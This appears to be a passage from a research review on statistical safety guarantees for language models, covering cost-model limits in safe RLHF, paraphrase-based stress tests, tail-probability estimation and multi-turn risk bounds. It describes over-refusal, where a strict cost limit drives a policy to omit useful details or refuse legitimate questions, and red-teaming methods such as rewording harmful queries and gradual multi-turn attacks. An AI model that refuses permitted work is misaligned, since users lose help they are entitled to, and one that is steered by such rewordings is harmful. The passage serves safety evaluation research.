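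The example doesn't apply to the loss that Dai and colleagues use, which includes a safety label for both responses in every comparison. The number of labels then grows as fast as the number of rankings, and the best cost for the second response is $-0.45$, which counts as safe. If training could also lower the first response's cost, it could satisfy all the rankings and labels at once. The measured false alarms are therefore stronger evidence than the theoretical explanation. Keyword sensitivity or unfamiliar prompts could also have caused the false alarms.

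A strict limit pushes the policy away from safe answers that the cost model wrongly flags. The policy may avoid alarming words, leave out useful details, or refuse, so users with legitimate questions get less help. If the cost model flags the refusal too, no answer meets the limit.

Replacing the cost model doesn't remove the trade-off. The CS-RLHF cost model was trained on 2,500 examples, which were labelled unsafe if they contained information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's purpose. This rule could itself cause refusals of legitimate questions. Experts also judged that 6% to 9% of the responses the model passed were unsafe. With that error rate, a certified limit of 1 in 10,000 would be almost meaningless as a statement about real harm.

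### Prompts that no one tested

Even a perfect check of 10,000 prompts covers only those exact wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer with an estimated probability of about 1 in a million, compared with 19% for the most harmful rewording.

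They then used the estimates to predict the risk on new queries. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 99.9% of queries stay below $\tau$, the chance that at least one of 3,000 new queries exceeds it is about 95%. The predictions were accurate when the researchers used 30% of the reworded queries to predict the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every query in the second group had a close paraphrase in the first. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new kinds of request.

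Any such prediction depends on where the prompts come from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by generating artificial prompts from a fixed random process. The method first finds prompts that cause moderately severe behavior, then searches near them for more severe cases. Multiplying the shares of prompts kept at each stage estimates the probability of the most severe behavior. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, four stages reach behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but it was tested on overlong and repetitive output, not harmful advice.

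The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the process that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often a problem will occur in real use. HC-RLHF's guarantee also depends on the mix of prompts and can fail if users reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

### Small risks over a conversation

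In a conversation, the model responds to the whole exchange so far, so each turn is effectively a new prompt. If every turn is safe with probability $p$, whatever happened before, a conversation of $k$ turns is entirely safe with probability at least $p^k$. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, calculate this bound for $p = 0.95$.

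| Turns | Guaranteed probability that every turn is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

They prove that this decline is unavoidable without further assumptions. If each turn is an independent draw, for instance, the probability is exactly $p^k$.

If each turn has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unsafe answer, a 20-turn conversation has up to about a 1 in 500 chance of containing one. To keep the whole conversation at 1 in 10,000, the developer could limit each turn to 1 in 200,000. Checking that limit would take about 600,000 responses, all of them safe, for each conversation history, and there are far too many possible histories to test.

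Liu and colleagues look for better guarantees by assuming that a safe conversation tends to stay well inside the safe region. They call this *safety persistence* and write $\beta$ for the probability that a turn is safe and keeps enough of its safety margin. Their bound, $\beta^k$, would improve on $p^k$ only if $\beta$ exceeded $p$, the worst-case probability of a safe turn. But $\beta$ cannot exceed $p$, because they define persistence to hold in every safe state and against every allowed attack, which means a turn is safe with probability at least $\beta$ even in the worst case. The formal guarantee also covers only attackers who change a few characters of a message, not those who start with innocent questions and gradually lead the model toward a harmful answer.

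Training on single prompts has the same problem. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's training loss on single prompts puts no useful limit on its risk in conversations unless we assume something about how the two are related. Two models can have the same loss even if one is safe at every turn of a conversation and the other is unsafe at every turn. If a model that has not yet failed has at least a 1% chance of failing at each turn, it will fail in at least 18% of 20-turn conversations.

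They also show that safety would carry over if each risky point in a conversation had a similar example in the training data, training greatly reduced the risk on that example, and the risk elsewhere did not rise. A developer can verify these conditions only by examining conversations. In tests on five models and seven multi-turn attacks, their method, which trained only on single prompts, reduced the average attack success rate to 29%, compared with 53% for earlier methods.
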